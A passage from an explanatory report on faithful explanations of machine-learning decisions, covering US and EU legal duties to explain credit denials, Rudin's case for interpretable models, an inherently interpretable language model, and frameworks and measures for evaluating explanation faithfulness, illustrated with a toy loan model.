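Federal regulators have since withdrawn much of the surrounding guidance. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed, as Shanklin and colleagues put it, that the duty to give accurate reasons applies undiminished to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on its sample denial forms. Its Federal Register notice (2025) says that it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance less burdensome, and that it is cutting its own enforcement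 back to what statutes require. The notice also says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the notice does not dispute the content of any of them.

A more substantial change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the new rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The effects test had allowed people to challenge a lending practice because of its unequal results, whatever the lender's reasons. NCLC notes that it had been in the regulation since 1977.

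Shanklin and colleagues find that none of this changed the duty to notify applicants or the text on accurate reasons. The reasons may matter more now. Regulation B still forbids lenders to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, but people can no longer rely on unequal results under it, so they have to show what the decision was based on.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

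The EU's version comes from data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the General Data Protection Regulation by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The dispute over what the firm now had to do went to the Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

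The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025, under which a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

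The phrase "actually applied" requires explanations to be faithful. But faithfulness is not sufficient, because the court also held that merely handing over the algorithm, which is as faithful as any description of the model could be, is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Checking such explanations is a separate difficulty. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General*, listed verification of the information's accuracy, and its consistency with the rating, among the issues in the case.

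Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based on high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the US text, it doesn't mention accuracy, but an explanation that misdescribed the system's role could hardly be meaningful.

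The starting date of the Article 86 right is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, so the right seems to have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. It is therefore uncertain how much an applicant can do with the right before December 2027.

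### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

All of these arguments hold only if a black box can have a faithful explanation. Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions people should stop trying to produce one and use interpretable models instead. She argues that a completely faithful post hoc explanation would make the black box redundant, so if people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. In her view, high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations that are wrong in places nobody knows.

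In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) restate and extend the dilemma, writing that the second model "is either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown".

The step to "wrong somewhere" is convincing for a surrogate that stands in for the whole model, but less so for an explanation of one decision. The denied applicant could be told, "Your score was 0.9, and without the missed payment in either record it would have been 0.3." That is exactly true. Nobody could use it to score other applicants, so it doesn't make the model redundant. It is incomplete, but an incomplete statement need not be wrong. Afroogh and colleagues' addition still applies, because someone has to know that the statement is true, and with a real black box that takes testing.

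The conclusion also depends on whether a good interpretable model exists. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and Carlson doubt that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and complain that most people never try to build an interpretable model. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, which did about as well as COMPAS, support this view for data that fits in a table with a few meaningful columns, as a lot of credit scoring and criminal justice data does. It is much harder to imagine a short list of rules that could summarise a contract or answer a patient's questions.

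Afroogh and colleagues accept the dilemma but propose a different solution: qualified experts would test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify that it works without claiming to explain its internals. This could justify relying on a model that nobody understands. But it would not help the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment, because knowing that a model is right 95% of the time doesn't tell her what went wrong in her case.

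### Building interpretability into a language model

Rudin's case had an obvious gap in language, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to fill in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. At Guide Labs, they built Steerling-8B, a model designed so that its output must pass through concepts people can name. They object that post hoc tools explain models that were not trained to be explained.

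To build a vocabulary of concepts, a system called Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with these concepts. A concept layer goes between the main network and the final step that chooses a token.

In an ordinary language model, the score for a candidate token y is h · W_y, where h is the list of numbers that the network has computed at that position and W_y is a list of learned weights for y. Steerling-8B builds h as a sum. If the parts h₁, h₂ and so on come from named concepts and u is whatever no named concept covers, then

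score(y) = h₁ · W_y + h₂ · W_y + … + u · W_y

The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the score. Developers can also turn a concept up or down, and the output changes accordingly.

The training also helps with testing which words mattered. Such tests usually involve deleting some words, which can produce text unlike anything the model has seen. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so it has a trained representation of "no information at this position", and text with missing words is familiar input.

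The loss in performance was moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, the loss stayed roughly constant, and measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. This is good evidence against the common assumption that interpretability reduces performance more as models grow. But Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so any claim about the largest models is an extrapolation.

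The exact sum also covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer, the standard kind of network for language, still works out which concepts are active, so a user may learn that a concept for "pain relief" raised the score of "ibuprofen" without learning why the network activated that concept. The remainder u has no name, and the sum is exact even if a concept's label describes it poorly. The design makes some statements about the model reliably true, which most post hoc methods cannot do, but the large part of the network that activates the concepts remains a black box.

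### When a faithful explanation is too large

A different objection, from work on graph neural networks, is that a fully faithful explanation may be useless. These networks represent data such as molecules as graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Some are meant to be explainable by design, because a selector picks a small part R of the graph and a predictor sees only R, as in the text models that Jacovi and Goldberg examined. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) checked such explanations with several faithfulness measures in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found faults in both the models and the measures.

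Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, 2025) show that, under idealised assumptions including perfect accuracy, training self-explainable graph neural networks (GNNs) rewards the smallest part of the graph that gets the same label on its own. This part can be a strange explanation. For example, a model that checks whether every node has an edge answers "no" for a graph with three nodes, only two of them connected. A person would point to the unconnected node. But any of the three nodes, shown to the model alone, has no edge and also gets "no", so the method may pick one of the connected nodes.

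They then scored such explanations for faithfulness. Δ is 1 if a change to the graph changes the label and 0 if it doesn't, and E[Δ] is the average over many changes:

- Sufficiency: Suf(R) = exp(−E[Δ]), for changes outside R
- Necessity: Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−E[Δ]), for changes to R

Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either of them is zero.

If a model answers "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge, the smallest explanation of its answer for a triangle is a single edge. While that edge remains, changing the rest of the triangle never changes the answer, so Suf = exp(0) = 1. Removing the edge doesn't change the answer either, because two others are left, so Nec = 1 − exp(0) = 0. The explanation's faithfulness is therefore zero. To score above zero, it would have to include every edge, even in a graph with ten thousand. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that faithful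 explanations can be prohibitively large and are also intractable to find. In another 2025 paper on graph networks, Azzolin, Longa, Teso and Passerini doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" in this setting, as Shanklin and colleagues report.

The loan model has the same structure. A missed payment in the credit file is enough for the model to deny the loan, but removing it doesn't change the decision as long as the bank has its own record of the missed payment.

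Yet the single edge correctly answers what is enough for a "yes", and is wrong only as an answer to what the "yes" depends on. Shanklin and colleagues argue that highlighted features don't settle which of these questions they are meant to answer, and that nobody can judge their accuracy until someone decides. The triangle result is therefore a reason not to design for the highest possible score on both questions at once, but it doesn't show that it is acceptable for an explanation to be false.

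It does weaken the claim that faithfulness matters most, if that means giving up any amount of readability for slightly more faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues look for a compromise. They found that the smallest explanations work well when the task is to spot a particular pattern in the graph. For other tasks, they added a simple, readable rule alongside the network, and the combination matched or outperformed the usual designs on three artificial and five real datasets.

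### Simplification and purpose

Science often explains things with statements that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it explains well why a heated tyre gets harder. If physicists can do this, it seems unreasonable to demand more of someone who explains a neural network.

A false formula can also work well for the loan model. Suppose someone describes the score as 0.1, plus 0.6 for A, plus 0.6 for B, plus 0.2 for D, which ignores the "or". This formula gives the right score for six of the eight possible applicants. For the two with the missed payment in both records, it gives 1.3 and 1.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.9. All four numbers are above 0.5, so the decisions are still right. An applicant who used the formula to work out which records to clear would choose the right ones.

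A developer would, because the formula suggests that the model counts the same missed payment twice, and might spend a week on a fault that isn't there. Simplifications work in physics because physicists know roughly where they break down. They know, for example, that the ideal gas law is no use for a gas that is about to turn liquid. A simplified explanation of a model is also acceptable if its readers know what it leaves out and don't need that part. The objection is right that a faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete, or even literally true in every detail. But that doesn't justify the letter that swaps the weights, which misleads almost everyone who uses it.

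Martens and colleagues take the point about purpose further, arguing that the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it, what they want it for and how much is at stake, so "good explanation" has no general definition. They list unfaithfulness as one of seven faults, without ranking them. In one of their examples, a rejected applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features. The list might be completely faithful and still not show the applicant that an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

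There is one fairly good reason to rank faithfulness above the other qualities, which is that unfaithfulness is harder for a reader to notice than obscurity. The applicant given 100 features knows that she doesn't understand them and can ask for something shorter, but she would have no cause to question a clear letter that gave the wrong reason. It therefore makes sense to guard against unfaithfulness first when the decision is serious and the reader can't test the model. Unfaithfulness matters much less in targeted advertising, which Martens and colleagues treat as low-risk.

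Some other faults are just as hard to notice. In another of their examples, a bank tells a woman that she would have got her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. The bank does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements can be true of the model, and the first gives her no reason to suspect the second.

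## Nauta et al.'s survey and the frameworks that followed

The bank in the last example told a woman the truth about its model, but left out that she would have got the loan if she were a man. An explanation can also be false or unreadable, and a single rating of "good" or "bad" would not show which fault it has. Researchers have therefore drawn up lists of properties an explanation should have, with separate tests for each. Nauta and colleagues published one of the longest, the Co-12 properties, and used it to sort the tests they found in several hundred papers. Faithfulness is one of the twelve, under the name "correctness".

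### Three levels of evaluation

An older scheme sorts tests by who takes part in them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded.** Experts do their real job, or part of it, with the explanations in front of them. The bank's loan officers might review applications this way while researchers count how many wrong denials they catch.
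- **Human-grounded.** Lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might read a denial letter and then predict the score of a slightly different applicant.
- **Functionally grounded.** Nobody takes part, and a computed score stands in for human judgement. Software might clear the applicant's credit file, run the model again and compare the change in the score with the number in the letter.

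Computed scores cost the least, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation works. For example, a researcher can claim progress by producing smaller decision trees if someone has already shown that people understand small trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed computed scores for methods at an early stage and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

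A more realistic test isn't always a better test of faithfulness. Unfaithful explanations might still help loan officers catch more errors, as they did for the users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system. Asking people to predict the model's output works better. Someone who believes the letter that cites only the credit file will predict 0.3 for an applicant with a clean credit file, a missed payment in the bank's own records and a short job history, when the model's output is 0.9. But a person who misread a faithful letter could make the same mistake, so the wrong prediction doesn't show whether the letter was unfaithful or the person misread it. A functionally grounded test avoids this problem because it doesn't involve human readers.

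### What the survey counted

In May 2021, Nauta and colleagues searched an index of computer science publications for papers with words such as "explain", "explanation" or "interpretable" in their titles. The search covered papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve major conferences, in fields including machine learning, computer vision and information retrieval, and found 606. They removed 112 workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, and another 133 that did not introduce, apply or evaluate a way of explaining a machine-learning model. Of the remaining 361 papers, 312 introduced a new explanation method.

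They used all 361 papers to collect tests, but only the 312 to find out how researchers evaluate their own methods:

- 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable.
- 58% included a quantitative evaluation.
- 22% included a study with users, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts.

Multiplying the last two percentages gives about 5%, or roughly 16 papers in seven years that tested a new method with experts in the field it was meant for. Over the period, the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly, the share with only anecdotes fell, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Roughly half of the papers at the more applied conferences relied on anecdotes alone, compared with 20–30% at the more theoretical ones.

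These figures describe the field before chatbots that explain their own answers came into wide use, and only 12% of the methods produced explanations in text. The search also missed papers whose titles used other terms, such as "transparency" or "feature attribution", and it covered no journals. None of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are common, so the 22% may be too low for research on explanations as a whole. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge missing relevant papers but consider their selection representative.

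### The twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues collected the properties of a good explanation from earlier writing and merged those that overlapped. They sorted the properties into three groups, covering an explanation's content, its presentation and its user. The last column of the table applies each property to the loan model.

| Group | Property | What it describes | A denial letter that does well |
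|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Gives the missed payment 0.6, as the model does |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Also mentions the job history and the "or" |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Is the same when the bank generates it again |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Barely changes for a nearly identical applicant with nearly the same score |
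| Content | Contrastivity | How well the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others | Shows what would have led to approval |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex the features in the explanation and their interactions are | Says "missed payment", not "risk variable 17" |
| Presentation | Compactness | The size of the explanation | Takes two sentences |
| Presentation | Composition | The format and organisation of the explanation | Puts the reasons in a clear order |
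| Presentation | Confidence | Whether the explanation includes accurate information about certainty | States how likely the model is to be wrong |
| User | Context | How relevant the explanation is to the user's needs | Concentrates on what the applicant can change |
| User | Coherence | How well the explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | Gives reasons that a loan officer finds sensible |
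| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with or correct the explanation | Comes with a tool for trying other answers |

Nauta et al. sum up correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". A letter that says only "Your short job history added 0.2" is correct but doesn't explain most of the applicant's score. If the letter instead lists everything the model uses, plus the applicant's postcode, which the model doesn't use, it is complete but partly false.

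They also divide completeness into reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal workings an explanation describes, and output-completeness, which is how well it accounts for the model's outputs. The full loan formula has both, but a surrogate model may have only output-completeness.

Nauta et al. call plausibility "coherence" and want researchers to measure it separately from correctness. For the husky classifier, a heatmap that highlights the snow is correct but not coherent.

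Completeness and compactness can also conflict, as the loan model shows. The bank denies any application that scores above 0.5. Suppose it explains the denial of the applicant with all three features by highlighting the ones that mattered. The survey's preservation check keeps only the highlighted features, and the decision should stay the same. Its deletion check removes them, and the decision should change.

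| Highlighted features | Score with only these | Score without these | Preservation check | Deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, denied | 0.9, denied | Pass | Fail |
| A and B | 0.7, denied | 0.3, approved | Pass | Pass |
| A, B and D | 0.9, denied | 0.1, approved | Pass | Pass |

Highlighting A alone gives the most compact explanation, but it fails the deletion check because B still causes the denial when A is removed. Adding B makes the explanation longer and more complete. Adding D as well makes it longer again without improving the result of either check, but completeness alone gives no reason to leave D out. Similarly, a heatmap that highlighted an entire photograph would pass both checks without showing which parts of the photograph mattered.

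Neither check depends on the size of the numbers in an explanation. A letter that assigned 0.1 to A and 0.7 to B would pass both, even though the model treats the two features identically.

### Which tests count as tests of correctness

Nauta and colleagues list six tests under correctness and four under completeness. The last column gives the number of papers they cite for each.

| Property | Test | Procedure | Papers |
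|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Model parameter randomisation | Scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes | 5 |
| Correctness | Explanation randomisation | Scramble an explanation built into the model, such as attention, and check that the output changes | 2 |
| Correctness | White box check | Explain a readable model as if it were a black box, then compare the explanation with the model | 7 |
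| Correctness | Controlled synthetic data | Design data so that the model has to rely on known features, then see whether the explanation names them | 18 |
| Correctness | Single deletion | Remove or alter one feature and compare the change in output with the feature's importance score | 10 |
| Correctness | Incremental deletion or addition | Remove or add features in order of importance and follow the output | 31 |
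| Completeness | Preservation check | Keep only what the explanation highlights | 16 |
| Completeness | Deletion check | Remove everything the explanation highlights | 6 |
| Completeness | Fidelity | Compare the explanation's outputs with the model's | 24 |
| Completeness | Predictive performance | Compare the explanation's outputs with the right answers | At least 19 |

Some of these choices differ from common usage, most clearly for fidelity. Many researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably, but Nauta and colleagues emphasise that "fidelity is not evaluating correctness". They cite a proof that for any classifier, someone can build another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail example also supports the survey's classification.

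The preservation and deletion checks are harder to classify. Nauta and colleagues treat them as tests of output-completeness, because both check whether the highlighted features are enough to account for the decision. Azzolin and colleagues build their faithfulness score for graph networks from much the same two ideas, which they call sufficiency and necessity. Nauta and colleagues put stability under continuity, but researchers who accept Jacovi and Goldberg's Prediction Assumption treat it as evidence about faithfulness. A reader who sees that a method "passed a faithfulness test" therefore needs to know which test was used.

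The boundaries between the properties aren't strict, and incremental deletion can measure three of them at once. If removing the most important features first lowers the output faster than removing features at random, that counts towards correctness. If the decision has changed by the time all the important features are gone, that counts towards output-completeness. The number of removals needed to change the decision measures compactness.

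Nauta and colleagues rank the properties by how often they were tested but do not give a total for each. Among the 181 papers that introduced a method and tested it quantitatively, coherence and output-completeness were tested most often, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity. Of these papers, 73 tested a single property, often coherence, 56 tested two, and only three tested more than four.

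This makes the 58% with quantitative evaluation less encouraging. Many of those papers measured how closely explanations matched human expectations, which is more rigorous than showing a few attractive examples but no better evidence of faithfulness. The survey cites 62 papers for comparing explanations with domain knowledge, twice as many as for incremental deletion, the most popular test of correctness.

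### Whether correctness comes first

Nauta and colleagues list correctness first in their table but do not rank it above the other properties. They want researchers to measure all twelve if possible and present the results as a profile, perhaps on a radar chart. They accept that a method may not do well on every property, and that which properties to emphasise may depend on the application. They consider any trade-off acceptable "as long as it is sufficiently motivated".

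Nauta and colleagues report a proposal by Herman to develop explanations in two steps. Developers would first optimise an explanation's content, especially its correctness and completeness, without trying to simplify it. They would then adapt it to its readers. Herman argued that separating the steps should speed up innovation and make evaluation cheaper. Nauta and colleagues mention this as one option and do not adopt it as a rule.

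A profile is more informative than one overall grade, but it can lead readers to treat a low score for correctness like a low score for format. If a loan letter gives the wrong reasons, the bank gains nothing by shortening it or sending the same letter every time. When people treat explanations as evidence, a minimum level of correctness has to come before any trade-offs. Nauta and colleagues hope for minimum standards eventually but do not set any.

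### Four properties instead of twelve

In the same year, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, tried to put the field's vocabulary in order by comparing formulas. They had found papers that used one term for different quantities, and different terms for the same quantity. One author's "robustness" was another's "stability" or even "fidelity". They restricted themselves to properties that a formula can describe, and found that almost all of them fell into four groups:

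- Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- Fidelity is their other name for faithfulness.
- Compactness is how little effort it takes to understand.
- Homogeneity is whether a property such as fidelity is equally good for different groups of people.

The Co-12 list has no separate entry for homogeneity, and the loan model shows why homogeneity matters. SHAP's explanation of the missed payment is misleading only for applicants whose missed payment appears in both records, and only people who have already borrowed from the bank can have one in its own records. The bank's existing customers would therefore get worse explanations than its new ones, and an average score over all applicants could hide the difference.

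Subhash and colleagues also argue that the purpose of an explanation determines which errors matter. A loan applicant who gets a list of things to change needs every item to work, so false entries are the main danger. A scientist looking for unknown protein interactions would rather have a few false entries than miss a discovery, because domain knowledge can help weed them out. In Nauta and colleagues' terms, the applicant needs correctness above all and the scientist needs completeness.

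They see the properties as a way to rule out unsuitable methods by computer before paying for studies with people. This requires knowing which properties matter for each task, and Subhash and colleagues describe matching methods to tasks as an unsolved "grand challenge".

### Software for running the tests

At the end of 2022, Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, looked for software that would save developers from programming each test from scratch. They found 17 toolkits that contained at least one way of evaluating explanations. They counted 86 measures in total and sorted them by the Co-12 properties.

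Quantus, which Le and colleagues recommend to most developers, covered six of the twelve properties, more than any other toolkit. Eight toolkits covered only one, most often correctness. None measured covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability, though Le and colleagues think user studies may suit some of these better than automatic tests. Feature attributions and heatmaps had more than 50 measures each, while decision trees and rules had two. Another toolkit, OpenXAI, comes with a public leaderboard, where developers can submit their scores, and artificial data for which the right explanation is known.

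They also checked whether different toolkits gave the same score for the same measure. They chose infidelity, which measures the gap between how the output changes when the input is altered and how the explanation implies it should change, so lower is better. They used three attribution methods to explain a model's classification of one handwritten digit, then scored the explanations with the measure's original code and three toolkits, all on default settings.

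| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

All four toolkits ranked the methods in the same order, but the gaps between scores varied widely. Saliency's score was barely worse than GradientShap's in Captum but about 200 times as high in Quantus. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to how each toolkit alters the input by default. Their test used a single image, so it is weak evidence that the order would usually hold. But it does show that an infidelity score of 5,000 in one paper cannot be compared with a score of 3 in another unless both papers report their software and settings.

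### The VXAI review

The largest collection of tests so far is in *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. VXAI is their abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI.

They searched three databases in January 2025, mainly for earlier reviews, and then followed the references back to the papers that had first proposed each test. They went through 1,459 articles and kept 362. Those papers contained more than 400 tests, many of them minor variations, which Dembinsky and colleagues merged into 41 groups. They classified each group in three ways:

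- By seven desired properties: parsimony (brevity), plausibility, coverage (whether every case gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.
- By the type of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples, surrogate models or text.
- By how much the test interferes with the model or the data. The mildest tests look only at the explanation and the input. Others observe the model's outputs, alter its inputs or alter the model itself, and the most demanding need data or models for which the right explanation is already known.

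The last classification is useful in practice. A bank that wants to check the explanation in one denial letter can alter the applicant's data and run the model again. If the bank retrained the model instead, it would learn more about the explanation method in general than about that letter.

Fidelity had by far the most tests, with 18 groups of tests measuring it directly and three partly, compared with 12 for plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues take this as support for their view that fidelity is fundamental, but the support is not very strong, since researchers may keep inventing fidelity tests because none has proved satisfactory. They found no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity, and few measures of any kind with a clear threshold for a good score. They suggest comparing explanations with random ones instead, which at least shows whether a method does better than chance.

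Text was the least covered type of explanation. Only two of the 41 groups had recorded uses with it, though Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 others could be adapted. This is a serious gap because people now often get text explanations from chatbots.

Unlike Nauta and colleagues, they propose a rough order of importance. Fidelity comes first because an explanation that need not be correct and complete "can be completely arbitrary". Consistency and continuity come next, followed by parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency treated as a bonus. Their best argument is the example of an explanation that names the same concept for every input. It would be perfectly consistent, continuous and brief, but it would give almost no information about the model. They add that a particular use may call for a different order.

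Their definition of fidelity combines correctness and completeness, which Nauta and colleagues treat separately. They defend combining them by arguing that a heatmap that misses important features misrepresents the model, just as one that includes irrelevant features does, and that tests can rarely distinguish the two faults. The distinction seems worth keeping even though it is hard to test. A US denial notice must give the principal reasons accurately but may leave out minor ones. A score that penalised omissions and falsehoods equally could rate an accurate notice that omits one reason no higher than a notice that gives a false one.

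Dembinsky and colleagues also combine things that Nauta and colleagues had separated in two of their other groupings. They count agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's as a test of fidelity. Their most frequently cited group, with 119 papers, combines tests on artificial data, where researchers know what the model should have used, with comparisons against human annotations. They warn that these comparisons tend to measure plausibility, but a reader who saw only the total of 119 could overestimate how many papers propose a real test of faithfulness.

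### What the schemes agree on

The schemes overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. The table matches their terms approximately and includes Quantus because many developers will meet its categories first.

| Question about the explanation | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Quantus | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the model? | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity | Faithfulness | Fidelity |
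| Does it match what people expect? | Coherence | – | Localisation | Plausibility |
| Is it similar for similar inputs? | Continuity | Robustness | Robustness | Continuity |
| Is it the same every time? | Consistency | – | – | Consistency |
| Is it easy to take in? | Compactness, covariate complexity | Compactness | Complexity | Parsimony |

All four distinguish how well an explanation matches the model from how simple it is, and the three that cover human expectations put them in a separate category. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against confusing plausibility with faithfulness has therefore become standard, at least in the literature on evaluation. The main disagreements are over whether completeness is a separate property and whether faithfulness should come first.

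### Whether practice has improved

Researchers have far better tools for evaluating explanations than they had in 2014, but it is much less clear that they use them. The survey by Nauta and colleagues found a modest improvement up to 2020, and no later count has used the same method. The VXAI review cannot show whether that improvement continued, because it excluded papers that only applied an existing test. It still describes evaluation as inconsistent and seldom systematic.

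In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the best-known recent figure on studies with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade, of which 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested an evaluation by people. Of those 253, 128 had carried one out, or 0.7% of all the papers found.

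The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. It also missed papers that mentioned their participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers themselves, found 22%. Nauta and colleagues also counted only papers that introduced a method, so the drop from 22% to 0.7% doesn't show that practice has got worse.

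A narrower result from the same study is more convincing. After removing 16 irrelevant papers, Suh and colleagues read the 237 whose titles or abstracts suggested an evaluation by people. Of these, 109 (46%) contained no such evaluation. Some only compared their explanations with existing human labels, which measures coherence and involves no users.

### Evaluation without people

The schemes have a similar weakness. The VXAI review excludes tests with people by design, and drops context and controllability from its list of properties partly for that reason. Nauta and colleagues keep both properties, but their main catalogue consists of automatic tests, with user studies in a supplement. Even context, which is about the user's needs, has two tests that require no users. One scores each change an explanation recommends by how hard it is to make, so that raising income by $5,000 is easier than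 raising it by $50,000 and becoming younger is impossible. The other simulates users with software, which assumes how a person would react to an explanation.

Researchers have good reasons to leave people out of tests of correctness. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, and penalise methods that follow the model more closely. User studies are also too slow to test the thousands of different explanations that a small change of settings can generate.

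Automatic tests still don't justify claims about people. A high score for correctness doesn't show that loan officers will notice more bad denials, or that applicants will know what to change. Dembinsky and colleagues accept this, and say that computed scores for parsimony and plausibility cannot replace asking whether an explanation helps anyone. Much of the field has ignored Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that experiments with people should usually come before the computed substitutes.

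Studies with people often fall short as well. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students in place of doctors or pilots. Participants often had to choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative, or answer yes or no when asked whether they found something explainable. An applicant who received the clear, sensible letter that gave only her credit file as the reason would probably have answered yes.

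## How faithfulness is measured

A clear, sensible explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its output, so researchers test explanations against the model. Most measures change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Others change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. A smaller group tests explanations on models whose reasons the researchers already know, often because they built them in.

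### Removing what the explanation highlights

Two common measures for rationales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Those marks can show whether a model's rationale is plausible. To find out whether the model relied on it, DeYoung and colleagues remove words and run the model again. Let s(x) be the model's score for its original answer on input x, and let R be the rationale:

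- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means that the model is nearly as confident with the highlighted words alone as with the full text. These are the deletion and preservation checks from Nauta and colleagues' catalogue, but they give a number instead of a pass or fail.

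In the loan model, removing a feature means setting it to 0. The applicant with all three features gets a score of 0.9, and A alone gives 0.7, so the sufficiency of the rationale {A} is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Removing A doesn't change the score when B is present, so the comprehensiveness of {A} is 0.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
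| {D} | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| {A, B, D} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

{A} does better than {D} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, so their ranking depends on which measure is used. Highlighting every word gives the best result on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of about the same length. When a method gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many of the top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset. Alternatively, they calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results for each measure.

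Their averaged results for film reviews show how far plausibility and faithfulness can come apart:

| Method | Agreement with people's marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random words | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention best matched the words people marked, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME barely beat random words at matching people's choices, yet it did best on both tests of faithfulness.

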